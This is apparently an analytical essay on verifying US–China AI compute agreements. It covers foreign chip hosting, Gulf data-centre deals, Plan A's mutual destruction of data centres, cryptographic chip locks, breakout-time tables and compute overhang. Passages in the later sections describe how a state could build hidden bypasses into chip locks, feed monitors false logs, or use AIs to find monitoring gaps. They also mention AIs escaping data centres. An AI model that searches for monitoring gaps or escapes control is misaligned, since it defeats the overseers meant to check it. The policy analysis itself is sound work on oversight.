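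The Framework's requirement to keep at least half the chips at home would work against an agreement to narrow the gap. North would have to keep 2 million chips at home, enough to break out in six months even if every foreign host cut it off at once. Extending that to 12 months would mean keeping no more than a million at home. The agreement would therefore need to cap the share kept at home rather than set a minimum.

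The 7% limit would be more useful because nobody could gain a decisive stock of chips by taking over a single site. North could place no more than 280,000 chips in any one country, so it would need at least 11 host countries for 3 million chips.

### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The Gulf projects that followed were much larger than the Framework would have allowed. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) describes a May 2025 deal for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. If these were B200s, one year's imports would equal 1.25 million H100-equivalents, 25 times the Framework's basic cap for the whole country. At full size, the campus could run about 6 million H100-equivalents, more than twice as many as ChinaTalk estimated were within China's reach at the end of 2025.

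In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42 is building the first part of the campus, a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. The first phase would probably have 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to The Times of Israel's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*. In late October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that G42 still expected the first 200 megawatts (4% of the planned campus) to start operating that year, but had given no date.

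Washington has meanwhile relaxed its conditions. In November 2025 it authorised G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to each buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. In July 2026 it dropped the licence requirement for many buyers in the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists these buyers as Emirati government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, including OpenAI and Oracle. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must become American companies by then or apply again.

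Leber and colleagues point out that the earlier security conditions and the limits on Chinese remote use of Emirati data centres came with the export licences. Buyers who no longer need a licence are free of both. The Commerce Department still bans some users and uses, and keeps an export control officer in the UAE. Its November 2026 rule against Chinese developers renting American computing power abroad could partly restore the limits on remote use, if the rule covers chips that Emirati companies own.

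Saudi Arabia's plans are smaller, and in August 2026 it did not yet have an exemption like the UAE's. Humain aims for 1.9 gigawatts by 2030, according to the Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*. It is authorised to receive up to 35,000 chips, equal to about 88,000 H100s, but the authorisation does not show how many it has received. Qatar signed a deal in November 2026. The deal is reportedly for up to 300,000 chips through 2028, two-thirds of them for data centres run by American companies, according to iFynx's *Qatar's 300,000 AI Chips* (2026).

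### Why the Gulf deals are not arms control

The Gulf deals guard against the diversion of chips to China and extend American influence. When the UAE deal was announced, the White House stressed "stringent measures to prevent diversion", and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it a milestone towards "U.S. AI dominance", as The Cipher Brief reported. CNAS supports such partnerships and wants them to draw undecided countries towards the United States, while the most advanced AI training stays in the United States or with its closest allies.

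None of this limits an American breakout. China has no inspectors at the sites and no say in who uses the chips, and no rule requires the host to cut off American companies if the United States breaks an agreement. The deals could even shorten the American breakout time. If North added a million chips in East and kept full use of them, it could break out in 2.4 months instead of 3.

The conditions are also American regulations, which Washington can change alone. Within 18 months, the rules for the UAE went from strict caps to licences with conditions, and then to no licences for approved buyers. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* recommends formal oversight of the Gulf deals, but as a way to make them a lasting competitive advantage.

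The deals show that companies will put valuable chips abroad and that a host may accept foreign conditions to get them. An agreement could reuse some of the Framework's procedures, such as reports of installed chips and identity checks on customers, if both rivals received the results.

### What a neutral host would have to accept

Inspectors from both sides would need permanent access to the site and its records. In the example, noticing a violation at once rather than after two months adds eight months of margin. Telling forbidden research from ordinary use would be as hard as at any other monitored site, but the inspectors would not need North's permission to stay.

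Each side would also need a way to have the other's chips switched off. As with digital licences to run chips, either side could abuse this power in an unrelated dispute, but a rule requiring both to consent would be useless. Negotiators could instead let each side trigger an automatic suspension of, say, three days while inspectors investigated. Suspending 3 million chips for that long would cost their owners roughly $150 million, judging by CoreWeave's revenue per chip, and a side that made a false complaint could be required to compensate them.

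A hosting agreement would need to limit the host's own use of the chips. If East kept a tenth of the hosted chips in return for hosting them, it would have 300,000, nearly as many as South. RUSI's *Silicon Sandstorms* warns that Gulf governments could turn advanced AI to surveillance, repression or military use. Paying the host in money instead would avoid creating a third AI power, though a host that wanted its own AI industry might refuse.

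Withdrawal rules would have to set when an owner could take its chips home. If North could leave the agreement and restart its 3 million chips at home within six months, its breakout time would be 7.5 months instead of 12. If East had to hold the chips for a year after North gave notice, North would complete its breakout with its remaining million chips before it got the others back, so the right to recover them would not shorten its breakout time. North would probably want East to promise to return the chips eventually, and some security in case it did not.

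Like locks, hosting narrows the gap between North's and South's breakout times only if it covers a larger share of North's chips than of South's. If East hosts 3 million of North's chips and South keeps all of its own at home, the gap falls from 27 months to 18, provided that East cuts North off at once. North would have to place 3.6 million chips abroad to close the gap completely.

### How hosting could fail

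#### The host seizes the chips

With 3 million chips, East could in theory break out in four months, much faster than South, but it would also need models and engineers. Leber and colleagues note that G42 has less talent and capacity than the American hyperscalers, so a similar host would probably take much longer than its chip count suggests. But it could rent the seized chips to somebody with better researchers.

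North could slowly weaken the host by withholding spare parts and software updates. A remote lock would work faster, but reliable ones are still in development. Spreading the chips over more hosts looks like the best protection available now. A host with 280,000 chips, the most the 7% rule would allow, would need almost 43 months to break out.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) warned the United States in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* against replacing its old dependence on Gulf oil with dependence on Gulf data centres. In an arms agreement, some dependence is intended, because hosting North's chips abroad restrains North only if it can lose them.

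#### The host takes sides

If East sided with South and gave it the 3 million chips, South would have 3.4 million and could break out in three and a half months, while North would need 12 months. If East sided with North, moving the chips abroad would have made no difference.

The UAE's neutrality would be doubtful. It hosts American troops, and Semafor's *Gulf states bet on AI investment to secure US backing* reports that Gulf governments hope hosting American AI will help secure American protection. China would have good reason to treat the Abu Dhabi campus as American in a breakout. Using a mixture of hosts would reduce the risk but not remove it. If hosts with half of the 3 million chips refused to cut North off, North would still have 2.5 million and could finish in less than five months.

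#### The owner keeps remote use

A neutral host might still act too late, because North could copy a finished model home before the host cut the connection. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. North could download it in about four and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. At a hundredth of that speed, the download would take more than 18 days.

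The Framework's limits on outgoing data could therefore be useful in an agreement, although they would also slow ordinary customers, especially those generating video. They would do little against AI systems doing research, because an idea for a better algorithm might fit on a page, and North could use it on its chips at home. Only inspection or a quick shutdown would stop that kind of remote use.

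#### An unrelated war reaches the site

In March 2026, after the United States and Israel bombed Iran, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and included a map of its supposed location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had also targeted.

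The UAE is redesigning the project. Most of the later capacity will probably go to sites across the country instead of the single campus, and officials are considering air defences, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, halls inside mountains. G42 says work is proceeding as planned. The Middle East Institute argues that the attacks did not scare investors away, but Leber and colleagues expect companies to build slowly as long as the war continues.

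After an attack of this kind, the parties to an agreement would argue over replacements. If North lost its 3 million chips in East and could rebuild the whole stock at home, its breakout time would return to three months. At the estimated American supply for 2026, it could obtain that many new chips in a little over two months. The agreement would have to require that replacements go to another host, because otherwise North might welcome the attack.

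The UAE's precautions would also complicate verification. Inspectors would have more sites to visit, and satellite images would show less of the underground buildings. A data centre inside a mountain would be safer from Iran, but a rival would find it harder to disable if the host refused to switch it off.

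## Placing each side's chips within the other's reach

A neutral host protects an agreement only if it cuts off the chips' owner in time. Under Plan A, the United States and China would instead each build their new data centres within the other's reach. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction. If the agreement failed, each side could make the other lose nearly all the chips it had built since signing, but would have to expect to lose its own.

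Plan A lets the stock of chips grow while governments hold AI capabilities back. If the deal collapsed, the race that followed would be much faster than one before the deal, so the plan needs a safeguard like this. One of the planners estimates a roughly 50% chance that such a deal would break down or seriously weaken within ten years.

### Mongolia, Canada and cold storage

New American data centres would go to Mongolia and new Chinese ones to Canada. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes these as the third countries where each side's sites would be most vulnerable to the other's armed forces. Mongolia borders only China and Russia, so American troops could not reach it without crossing one of them.

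In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said that cheating, a war over Taiwan or one side's refusal to keep sharing information could lead each country to try to seize the other's sites. China would move to take over the American sites, where the staff would probably wreck their own chips to keep them out of Chinese hands. The United States would do the same to the Chinese sites in Canada.

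The planners want each side to be able to destroy the other's chips without killing many people. To destroy a data centre in Northern Virginia, China would have to fire missiles at the outskirts of Washington, which could start a world war. If the sites were abroad but far from the rival, the owner might be able to defend them, or the rival might decide that an attack was not worth it.

Each side would also keep a reserve in "cold storage", roughly equal to what it had before the deal. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a July 2026 critique by the research group Forethought, gives the following shares.

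| | Share of computing power in 2040 | Share of the reserves |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 80% |
| China | 20% | 8% |
| All other countries | 45% | 12% |

A collapse would therefore turn an American lead over China of a little under 2 to 1 into one of 10 to 1. It would also destroy nearly all the chips. Hamamoto reports that the scenario has 60 billion H100-equivalents worldwide by 2034. If the reserves together matched the 200 million that existed at the start of 2029, only one chip in 300 would survive.

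### Breakout times before and after a collapse

Suppose North has 4 million chips and South has 400,000 when they sign the agreement. They put those chips in storage and build new ones abroad until North has 35 million and South has 20 million. As before, a breakout takes 12 million chip-months. For simplicity, we assume stored chips can start work at once, although reinstalling them might take a couple of months.

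| Situation | Ratio of chips | North's breakout time | South's breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 10 to 1 | 3 months | 30 months |
| New data centres built | 1.75 to 1 | 10 days | 18 days |
| Collapse, new chips destroyed | 10 to 1 | 3 months | 30 months |
| Collapse, nothing destroyed | 1.9 to 1 | 9 days | 18 days |

Destruction restores the two states' original breakout times, including the gap between them. Even with instant detection, South would need four months to respond, so perfect destruction would still leave North's margin at −1 month.

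Negotiators could fix this by choosing different reserves.

| North's reserve | South's reserve | North's margin | South's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 400,000 | −1 month | 26 months |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 8 months | 116 months |
| 800,000 | 400,000 | 11 months | 26 months |
| 400,000 | 400,000 | 26 months | 26 months |

The second row may be the easiest to negotiate, since North keeps its tenfold lead and South still gets time to react. But small reserves help only if the factories also stop making chips. If North's factories could deliver a million chips a month, a reserve of 1 million would grow fast enough for North to finish in 4 months instead of 12, and its margin would drop to zero.

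Better algorithms would also survive the destruction. Under Plan A, regulators decide which published methods are too dangerous to use. Forethought points out that a state leaving the deal could start using all the banned methods at once. If those methods cut the computation needed for a breakout to a tenth, North could finish in nine days with its reserve of 4 million chips.

### Approval messages

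The second safeguard is electronic. American chips would stop working unless they regularly received a coded message from China, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) distinguishes between controlling where AI hardware goes and changing how it is designed, and Plan A would do both. Kokotajlo recommends using both safeguards but thinks either might be enough.

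Digital signatures would be a natural way to build the electronic one. China would hold a secret key, and each American chip would contain a matching public key that could be used to check China's signatures but not to forge them. At intervals the chip would generate a random number. China would sign that number along with the chip's identity and an allowance of work, and the chip would stop when it had used up the allowance. The random number would keep the owner from reusing an old message. An allowance of work is safer than a time limit because the owner could not extend it by slowing the chip's clock.

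North's 35 million chips need about 10 days for a breakout, so with a day's allowance they could do up to a tenth of the work after South stopped signing. With a week's allowance, they could do two-thirds. But if the allowance lasted only an hour, a broken cable or a fault in South's signing office could shut down much of North's economy.

Nobody has shown that such a lock would hold against a government with its own chip engineers. A state would often be making the chips that its rival's lock was supposed to stop, so it could build in a hidden bypass. Test shutdowns would not necessarily expose the bypass, because the chips could shut down in every test but keep running after a real order. Harack and colleagues note that inspectors could not rule out a bypass without destroying the chip.

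Designers of verification systems try not to depend on chips that both sides must trust. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design that keeps the few components that must be trustworthy as simple as possible and never relies on tamper-evident seals or signing keys alone.

Only some of this applies to an off-switch. Negotiators could put the lock in a simple power controller that both sides could take apart, but the owner might wire around it. Inspectors can re-examine doubtful evidence later, but an off-switch has to work at the moment its owner most wants it to fail. Kokotajlo accepts that somebody might hack the locks, and sees placing chips at foreign sites as cruder but harder to cheat.

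### Detecting a breakout in time

Forethought's first worry is that detection could take days, and by then a breakout might be finished or well advanced. In the next table, a state secretly starts a breakout on its new chips and sends its results home as it goes. After its rival destroys those chips, the state continues with its reserve.

| Time until the new chips are destroyed | North finishes after | South finishes after |
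|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 30 months |
| 1 day | 2.7 months | 28 months |
| 5 days | 1.7 months | 22 months |
| 10 days | Less than 2 weeks | 14 months |
| 18 days | 10 days, before the destruction | 18 days |

Forethought thinks that a breakout late in the plan might take as little as a day, which would shorten these days to hours. The cheating state could also have millions of expert-level AIs looking for gaps in the monitoring. Forethought suggests that developers everywhere should build their AIs to refuse such work, but admits this is tricky because the people strengthening the monitoring need to look for the same gaps.

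Kokotajlo proposes publishing research logs in real time. A company audited once a month would have weeks to cheat between visits, and it might persuade the auditors that dangerous training was harmless safety research. With live public logs, rival companies and foreign governments could raise the alarm at once, and the rival companies would have the expertise and motive to do so. This looks like a good safeguard against a reckless company, but it is less convincing against a state that has broken into the monitoring system and is feeding it false logs.

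Limits on outgoing data would also help. Astral Codex Ten describes data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and with searches of everyone who enters or leaves. These measures are meant to keep AIs from escaping, but they would also make it harder for an owner to save a model before the chips were destroyed, if the rival could check the connection. Ideas for better algorithms could still get out.

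### Destroying the chips in time

A state planning a breakout could prepare to defend its data centres. Forethought imagines it secretly disabling the off-switches, disrupting the other side's military operations and flying in troops to hold the sites. It might also prepare to destroy the other side's data centres as soon as anyone discovered the breakout. To counter this, Forethought suggests keeping the owner's forces out of the area around its data centres, and preferably out of the host country and its neighbours.

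Such a ban seems easy to verify for bases and warships, but it would not prevent an airlift. If North could hold out at its sites in Mongolia for five days, it would almost halve the time it needed, and if it could hold out for 11 days, it would finish by then.

The self-destruct system also has to work. If South captured North's 35 million chips intact and added them to its own 20 million, it could break out in less than a week. An unreliable system would therefore give each side a reason to attack first, even if nobody had cheated. The charges would need to be hard to disarm but very unlikely to go off by accident.

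### Choosing to destroy them

Forethought is most worried that a government would decide not to act after the other side breaks the deal. Suppose the United States breaks it. If China destroys the American data centres, it has to expect the United States to destroy the Chinese ones. If China does nothing, both countries keep their data centres and race.

The comparison with nuclear weapons weakens the case for the plan here. Nuclear deterrence is meant to keep both sides from attacking, and fear of retaliation helps it do so. In Plan A, the side that discovers a violation is supposed to attack, and fear of retaliation discourages it from doing so. A government facing incoming nuclear missiles also expects to lose its cities whether or not it fires back, whereas one that discovers an AI breakout still has all its data centres and would lose them by responding.

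The threat is weakest against the state with more chips. Whether China punishes an American breakout or the United States punishes a Chinese one, the American lead grows from 1.75:1 to 10:1. Punishing an American breakout would still gain China time, because the breakout would take months instead of days. But Forethought expects the United States to have saved its best models and algorithms by then, so China would face a rival ahead in both software and chips.

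Each side would have to expose more than its data centres, because surviving chip factories could soon replace the lost chips and surviving robots could build new factories. Plan A puts factories and robots in special zones that the other side can also destroy. By the 2030s of the scenario, these would make up most of the physical economy. Forethought notes that Nvidia persuaded the US government to drop export controls on some of its chips, and expects far stronger lobbying against destroying the whole industry.

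#### Kokotajlo's reply

Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be enormous and says that it should be. If destroying chips were cheap, governments would threaten to do it over tariffs. The plan reserves it for something even worse, such as a rival's attempt to gain complete control through superintelligence, and leaves lesser disputes to ordinary diplomacy. In effect, a government would act only if

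chance of disaster × loss from disaster > cost of losing its own chips

If disaster were ten times as bad as losing the chips, the government would act once it put the chance of disaster above 10%. If its chips then became five times as valuable, it would wait until the chance was above 50%. The threat would therefore get weaker as the economy came to depend on AI. A rival could also stay below the 10% threshold by moving in small steps. Five steps that each carried an 8% chance of disaster would together carry a 34% chance.

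Kokotajlo concedes that leaders might not go through with destroying chips. A new American president might decide that there was a safe route to superintelligence and press ahead, while other governments doubted the evidence but were not frightened enough to wreck their economies. Kokotajlo thinks the world would still be better off than without a deal, because governments would have had several years to study the problem and the risk would have seemed fairly low to them. That comparison is fair if their judgement is sound. But the planners' greatest worry is that regulators will approve something dangerous, and being able to destroy chips does not help a government that sees no danger.

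#### Taking the decision away from people

As a possible fix, Forethought suggests that, as the stock of chips grew, very reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres after detecting a violation, without waiting for a leader's approval. This would make the threat more believable but would risk an accident. Even a 1% annual chance of a false alarm would mean an almost 10% chance of needlessly wrecking the world's data centres within ten years.

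Automation would also require the parties to define a violation in advance. In Kokotajlo's example, a company develops a way for AIs to keep learning on the job, which some experts think is dangerous and others do not. A sensor cannot settle such a dispute. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that *AI 2040* has no procedure for settling it either, and objects that the plan explains how each side could destroy the other's chips but not how the two would make decisions together.

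### A third strong power

The arrangement gets harder with more than two strong parties. Forethought assumes that if Europe caught up, it would have to put some of its data centres within American reach and some within Chinese reach. The United States could then destroy only some of Europe's chips and would have to rely on China to destroy the rest. China and Europe could also break out together.

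If Europe had 20 million chips in the example and half were within South's reach, North could not reach those 10 million. A breakout using them would take about five weeks, while North would need three months with its reserve.

Approval messages would handle this better than geography, because several governments could issue them jointly, though each would then have a veto. In Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, says this could let any one of two to five parties start a "global compute winter". He prefers that to letting a few powers cut off whomever they dislike while exempting themselves.

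The host countries might want a switch of their own. Kokotajlo says Mongolia would gain real power over the chips on its soil and could also ask for part ownership and access to information. This might persuade it to accept, but it would add to the complicated bargaining Kokotajlo expects over who may destroy what.

### What could survive without foreign siting

Placing data centres in foreign countries may be politically impossible. Zvi quotes a critic, Kyle Corbitt, who cannot imagine Canadian voters allowing thousands of Chinese data centres placed there because the United States could easily attack them. Zvi thinks voters might accept them if the economics were favourable, and Kokotajlo would look for another host if Canada refused. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient territory rather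 than states with their own interests, and that making data centres vulnerable does not necessarily make the situation stable.

Approval messages could work without foreign sites. Each side would keep its new chips at home, and the other could stop them but not destroy them. If North left the agreement openly, it would start with its 4 million reserve chips while its engineers tried to break the locks on the other 35 million. It would finish in about five weeks if the locks held for a month, and in about nine weeks if they held for two. Locks that held for three months would protect South as well as destroying the chips would, because North could finish in that time with its reserve alone. If the reserve were 1 million chips, the locks would have to hold for a year to give South the same protection.

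Shutting chips off is also less drastic than destroying them. Judging by CoreWeave's 2025 revenue, stopping all 55 million new chips in the example would cost their owners about $900 million a day, while replacing them at the 2025 price of an H100 would cost about $1.7 trillion. A government would be much more willing to order a brief suspension, so a rival would have more reason to take the threat seriously. But governments would also be more tempted to misuse a shut-off in a trade dispute.

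Live research logs and agreed reserves do not depend on foreign sites either. The logs would be useful under almost any agreement, but the reserves would mean little unless somebody could remove the rest of the chips. With the data centres at home, that would require either trusting the locks or bombing the rival's territory.

For now, the most acceptable safeguard is also the least proven. An agreement signed before reliable locks exist would be safer if it kept the stock of chips from growing. Forethought leans towards this approach, with AI advancing slowly through better software instead, because adding chips later would be easier than persuading their owners to give them up. Kokotajlo calls it a "very reasonable" alternative, though one with a drawback, since governments can destroy data centres but cannot uninvent algorithms.

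## Cutting the leader down or letting the follower catch up

Plan A would bring American and Chinese computing power closer together by leveling up, which means letting both stocks grow but China's grow faster. In 2040 the United States would have 35% of the world's computing power and China 20%, a ratio of 7 to 4. Negotiators could reach the same ratio with far fewer chips by cutting the American stock, which is leveling down.

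The table applies this ratio to North and South at three totals. As before, a breakout takes 12 million chip-months, and detection and response together take six months.

| Arrangement | North's chips | South's chips | North's breakout time | South's breakout time | North's margin | South's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 million | 400,000 | 3 months | 30 months | −3 months | 24 months |
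| Leveling down | 700,000 | 400,000 | 17 months | 30 months | 11 months | 24 months |
| Leveling up | 7 million | 4 million | 1.7 months | 3 months | −4.3 months | −3 months |
| Leveling up further | 35 million | 20 million | 10 days | 18 days | −5.7 months | −5.4 months |

In the last row the margins are almost equal, but neither state could stop the other. Gan's model of a pause also counts against leveling up, because a follower with more chips catches up sooner. The argument for leveling up therefore needs a reason other than breakout times.

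### The case for leveling up

Plan A argues for more chips mainly because they would let developers use safer methods that take more computation. Many current models reason in written steps, which people can read and check for signs of deception. A model might need less computation if it reasoned in strings of numbers that nobody can read, a method known as neuralese. Governments could ban neuralese and let developers make up for the lost efficiency with extra chips. If readable reasoning took ten times the computation, a developer with ten times the chips could use it and get the same results. Forethought, although critical of the plan, considers this a major advantage.

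Extra chips could also run more AI systems that do safety research. One of the planners guesses that making superintelligence safe might take hundreds or thousands of years of work at human speed, which AI systems could do much faster. On this view, a five-year slowdown with a lot of this work could be better than a ten-year slowdown without it.

Chips are also easier to guard than ideas, so the planners would like AI to improve mainly through larger training runs. A hidden project with few chips could not copy those runs even if it knew every method.

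Finally, letting the follower grow gives it a reason to stay in the deal. China's share of the world's computing power would rise from 8% before the deal to 20% in 2040, but would fall back to 8% if the deal collapsed and both sides destroyed the new data centres. If the deal instead narrowed the gap by cutting the leader's computing power, China would have fewer new chips to lose by leaving, though it would still lose the limit on its rival.

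This incentive depends on the destruction happening. Forethought fears that it would not, and that China would then enter the race in a much stronger position than today. China would have more than half as many chips as the United States, and developers everywhere would have published their algorithms. Even after the destruction, China would keep those algorithms and probably the latest chip technology. Forethought thinks that China, given its industrial strength, could end up dominant, perhaps under a single global dictator. It still expects Plan A's reduction in the risk of an AI takeover to outweigh this danger. A Chinese critic could make a similar case against any plan that preserved the American lead.

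### How much faster a later race could be

A compute overhang is computing power that builds up during a pause and would speed up AI development if the pause ended. Forethought's term for this, "dry tinder", also covers a stock of banned algorithms. The worry is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. Forethought calculates that if Plan A broke down in 2033, the explosion would be about 25 times faster than without the extra chips. If it broke down in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times faster.

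The calculation uses the planners' growth rates, under which the world's stock of computing power multiplies by about 5 each year from 2030 to 2033 and by 1.3 to 2 each year from 2034 to 2040. Three years of fivefold growth multiply the stock by about 125. A fourth year of fivefold growth and six years in the middle of the slower range multiply it by another 80. Forethought rounds both figures to 100, for a total increase of 10,000 times.

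The AI Futures Project also estimates that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Therefore

speed-up = 5ⁿ

where n is the number of times the stock has grown tenfold. A hundredfold increase gives 5² = 25, and a ten-thousandfold increase gives 5⁴ = 625. An explosion that would have lasted a year would last about two weeks in 2033 or 14 hours in 2040.

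This result depends mostly on the rule that ten times the chips gives five times the speed. Governments could limit the growth in chips, but they could not choose how much extra chips speed up research. Under Gan's square-root rule, each tenfold increase in chips gives only a 3.2-fold speed-up. A commenter on Forethought's critique objects that some steps take a fixed time. If developers must wait a week for an experiment's results, more chips will not shorten that wait. The next table shows how much these assumptions matter for an explosion that would otherwise last a year.

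| Assumption | Length in 2033 | Length in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the chips gives 5 times the speed | 2 weeks | 14 hours |
| Ten times the chips gives 3.2 times the speed | 5 weeks | 4 days |
| 5 times the speed, but a tenth of the original year cannot be shortened | 7 weeks | 5 weeks |

The figure of 600 therefore depends heavily on how much of the work needs fixed time. If even a tenth does, the speed-up can never exceed ten. But five weeks would still be too short for North and South, which need six months to detect a breakout and respond.

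The overhang would also increase the number of projects able to start an explosion. If the world's stock of computing power grew ten-thousandfold between 2030 and 2040, a company with 1% of it in 2040 would have 100 times as much as the whole world had in 2030. Forethought argues that this would make the pause unstable, because each project might decide to go first for fear that another was about to break out.

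How much this matters depends on how dangerous a race would be without the deal. Forethought points out that somebody who is already 99% certain of extinction loses little if the explosion goes 100 times faster. Somebody who puts the risk at 10% and expects a chip shortage to prevent an explosion has much more to lose, because on that view Plan A might create the danger it was meant to avert.

### Pausing chips first

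Forethought leans towards an alternative, slow progress through better software, which would begin with a ban on new chips and new chip factories. This would keep the overhang small, but developers would have to work with less capable models and eventually learn to make neuralese safe. One of Plan A's authors accepts that limits on computing power would be easier to enforce than limits on algorithms.

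Forethought mainly argues that governments should keep their options open while they learn whether they can detect violations quickly, destroy data centres reliably and eliminate hidden projects. If they began with software and could not make the new methods safe, they could switch to adding chips, although building them would take time. But they would have to scrap very expensive data centres and factories if they began with chips and then found that they could not detect or stop a breakout.

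Kokotajlo's point that nobody can uninvent an algorithm weakens this argument, because software progress is irreversible too, whereas governments could destroy chips if they had the will. Forethought admits that software progress is also likely to reach hidden projects.

The planners estimated how much would leak under three levels of secrecy. They assumed that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from larger training runs. Separating the two shows what might happen if all progress came from algorithms and data.

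| Secrecy | Progress leaked, half from software | Progress leaked, all from software | Safety-relevant information that reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers publish nearly all their methods | 38% | 67% | 90% |
| Selected auditors and researchers publish redacted reports | 24% | 47% | 40% |
| Auditors and researchers stay cut off from the outside world | 7% | 14% | Almost none |

Relying on software roughly doubles the leakage at every level. Governments could reduce it to 14% with the strictest secrecy, but outsiders would then have almost no way to judge whether the permitted research was safe. These percentages are the planners' guesses, though the trade-off between leakage and outside scrutiny seems real.

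Forethought suggests improving security and favoring algorithms that work only at large scale, so that a small hidden project could not use them. Developers could also tailor their software to their own hardware, so that stolen software would run badly on other chips. Nobody has shown how effective these measures would be. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer and thinks the planners are also unsure.

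### How likely the deal is to fail

The overhang matters because the deal may not last. The planners estimate about a 50% chance that it breaks down or is seriously weakened within ten years, and about a 20% chance that a covert project overtakes it. Both figures are judgements rather than measurements, since no comparable agreement exists.

A 50% chance of a breakdown over ten years is about 6.7% a year if the risk is constant. The chance would be 19% in the first three years and 31% in the following seven. Most of the risk therefore falls after 2033, when the overhang would already be large.

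The planner who made the 20% estimate thinks a breakdown is a bigger danger than a covert project overtaking the deal, which would be slightly worse but is less likely. The planner gives a 95% chance of a great future if Plan A runs for ten years as intended, 50% if governments only impose harsh caps on computing power for ten years, and 20% with no slowdown.

Suppose either kind of deal has a 50% chance of breaking down. Suppose also that the overhang turns every breakdown of Plan A into a disaster, while a breakdown of the caps returns the world to a 20% chance of ending well. Combined with the earlier numbers, and leaving covert projects aside, these assumptions give Plan A a 47.5% chance of ending well and the caps 35%. Plan A comes out ahead only because its author expects the caps to go so badly. If a better-run slowdown with few chips had a 75% chance of success when it lasted, the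 two would be equal. Whether leveling up is worth the overhang depends heavily on how much good safety research developers could do without the extra chips.

### The case for leveling down

MIRI's researchers are much less hopeful that developers could use more chips safely. They think nobody, including any regulator, knows how to make superintelligence share human values, so supervised growth would still end in catastrophe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and they would halt development for decades if necessary.

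The draft agreement limits training and research more than the number of chips, so by itself it would leave the American lead in hardware in place. But the new chips that Plan A calls for would be of little use during a halt, and governments could combine the halt with a fabrication freeze or a build-down. North would then have 700,000 chips instead of 35 million if the agreement failed, and South would have 11 months to spare instead of none.

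The main drawback is the loss of useful AI, including whatever help more advanced systems might have given scientists and doctors. People could keep using existing models, but the draft would block most of what developers might build next. MIRI's researchers estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the proposed limit. Better algorithms now let developers achieve more with smaller training runs, but the draft also restricts research on such algorithms.

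Cutting chips would also reduce the use of existing models. If the United States cut its stock to the 1.12 million H100-equivalents that Chinese owners had at the end of 2025, the whole country would have less computing power than OpenAI alone was using then, about half of it to serve customers. Under a deep cut, either every other American company would have to share what little was left, or users would have to accept slower and scarcer services.

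MIRI's researchers also list costs to industry and financial markets, possible leaks of sensitive information to inspectors, and some risk that governments would abuse their new powers. They consider these acceptable because they expect the alternative to be worse. Someone who thinks superintelligence is probably safe would reasonably disagree.

A long halt could also break down early. If its chance of failing in each decade were 50%, the same as Plan A's in its first decade, it would have only a one in four chance of lasting 20 years. Plan A cites the risk of breakdown as an argument against a complete halt, since a halt that ended early might leave the world little safer than before. But the same risk is also a reason to have fewer chips at the time of any breakdown.

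Third countries would limit the benefit too. MIRI's researchers think a Chinese company might catch up about six months after a halt by the United States alone, and somebody else might catch up a couple of years after a halt by both the United States and China. A low ceiling needs wide enforcement because more countries can afford enough chips to exceed it.

### Chip sales to China

The United States has already tried a form of leveling up without an agreement by approving sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) explains the terms, which took effect in January 2026 and also cover AMD's MI325X and similar chips. Officials review each application separately. The seller must show that the exports will not reduce the production capacity available to American customers,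 that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product.

A separate rule imposes a 25% tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way to China. Sales to China are also limited to half the volume that American customers buy. None of these terms requires China to restrain its AI development or admit inspectors.

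#### Approvals and deliveries

The United States has approved the sale of far more AI chips to China than have been delivered. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (November 2026) showed that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that the government had approved more than 879,000. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

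In July, a US commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent began in August under Chinese import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had to keep most of its US-approved allowance outside the mainland.

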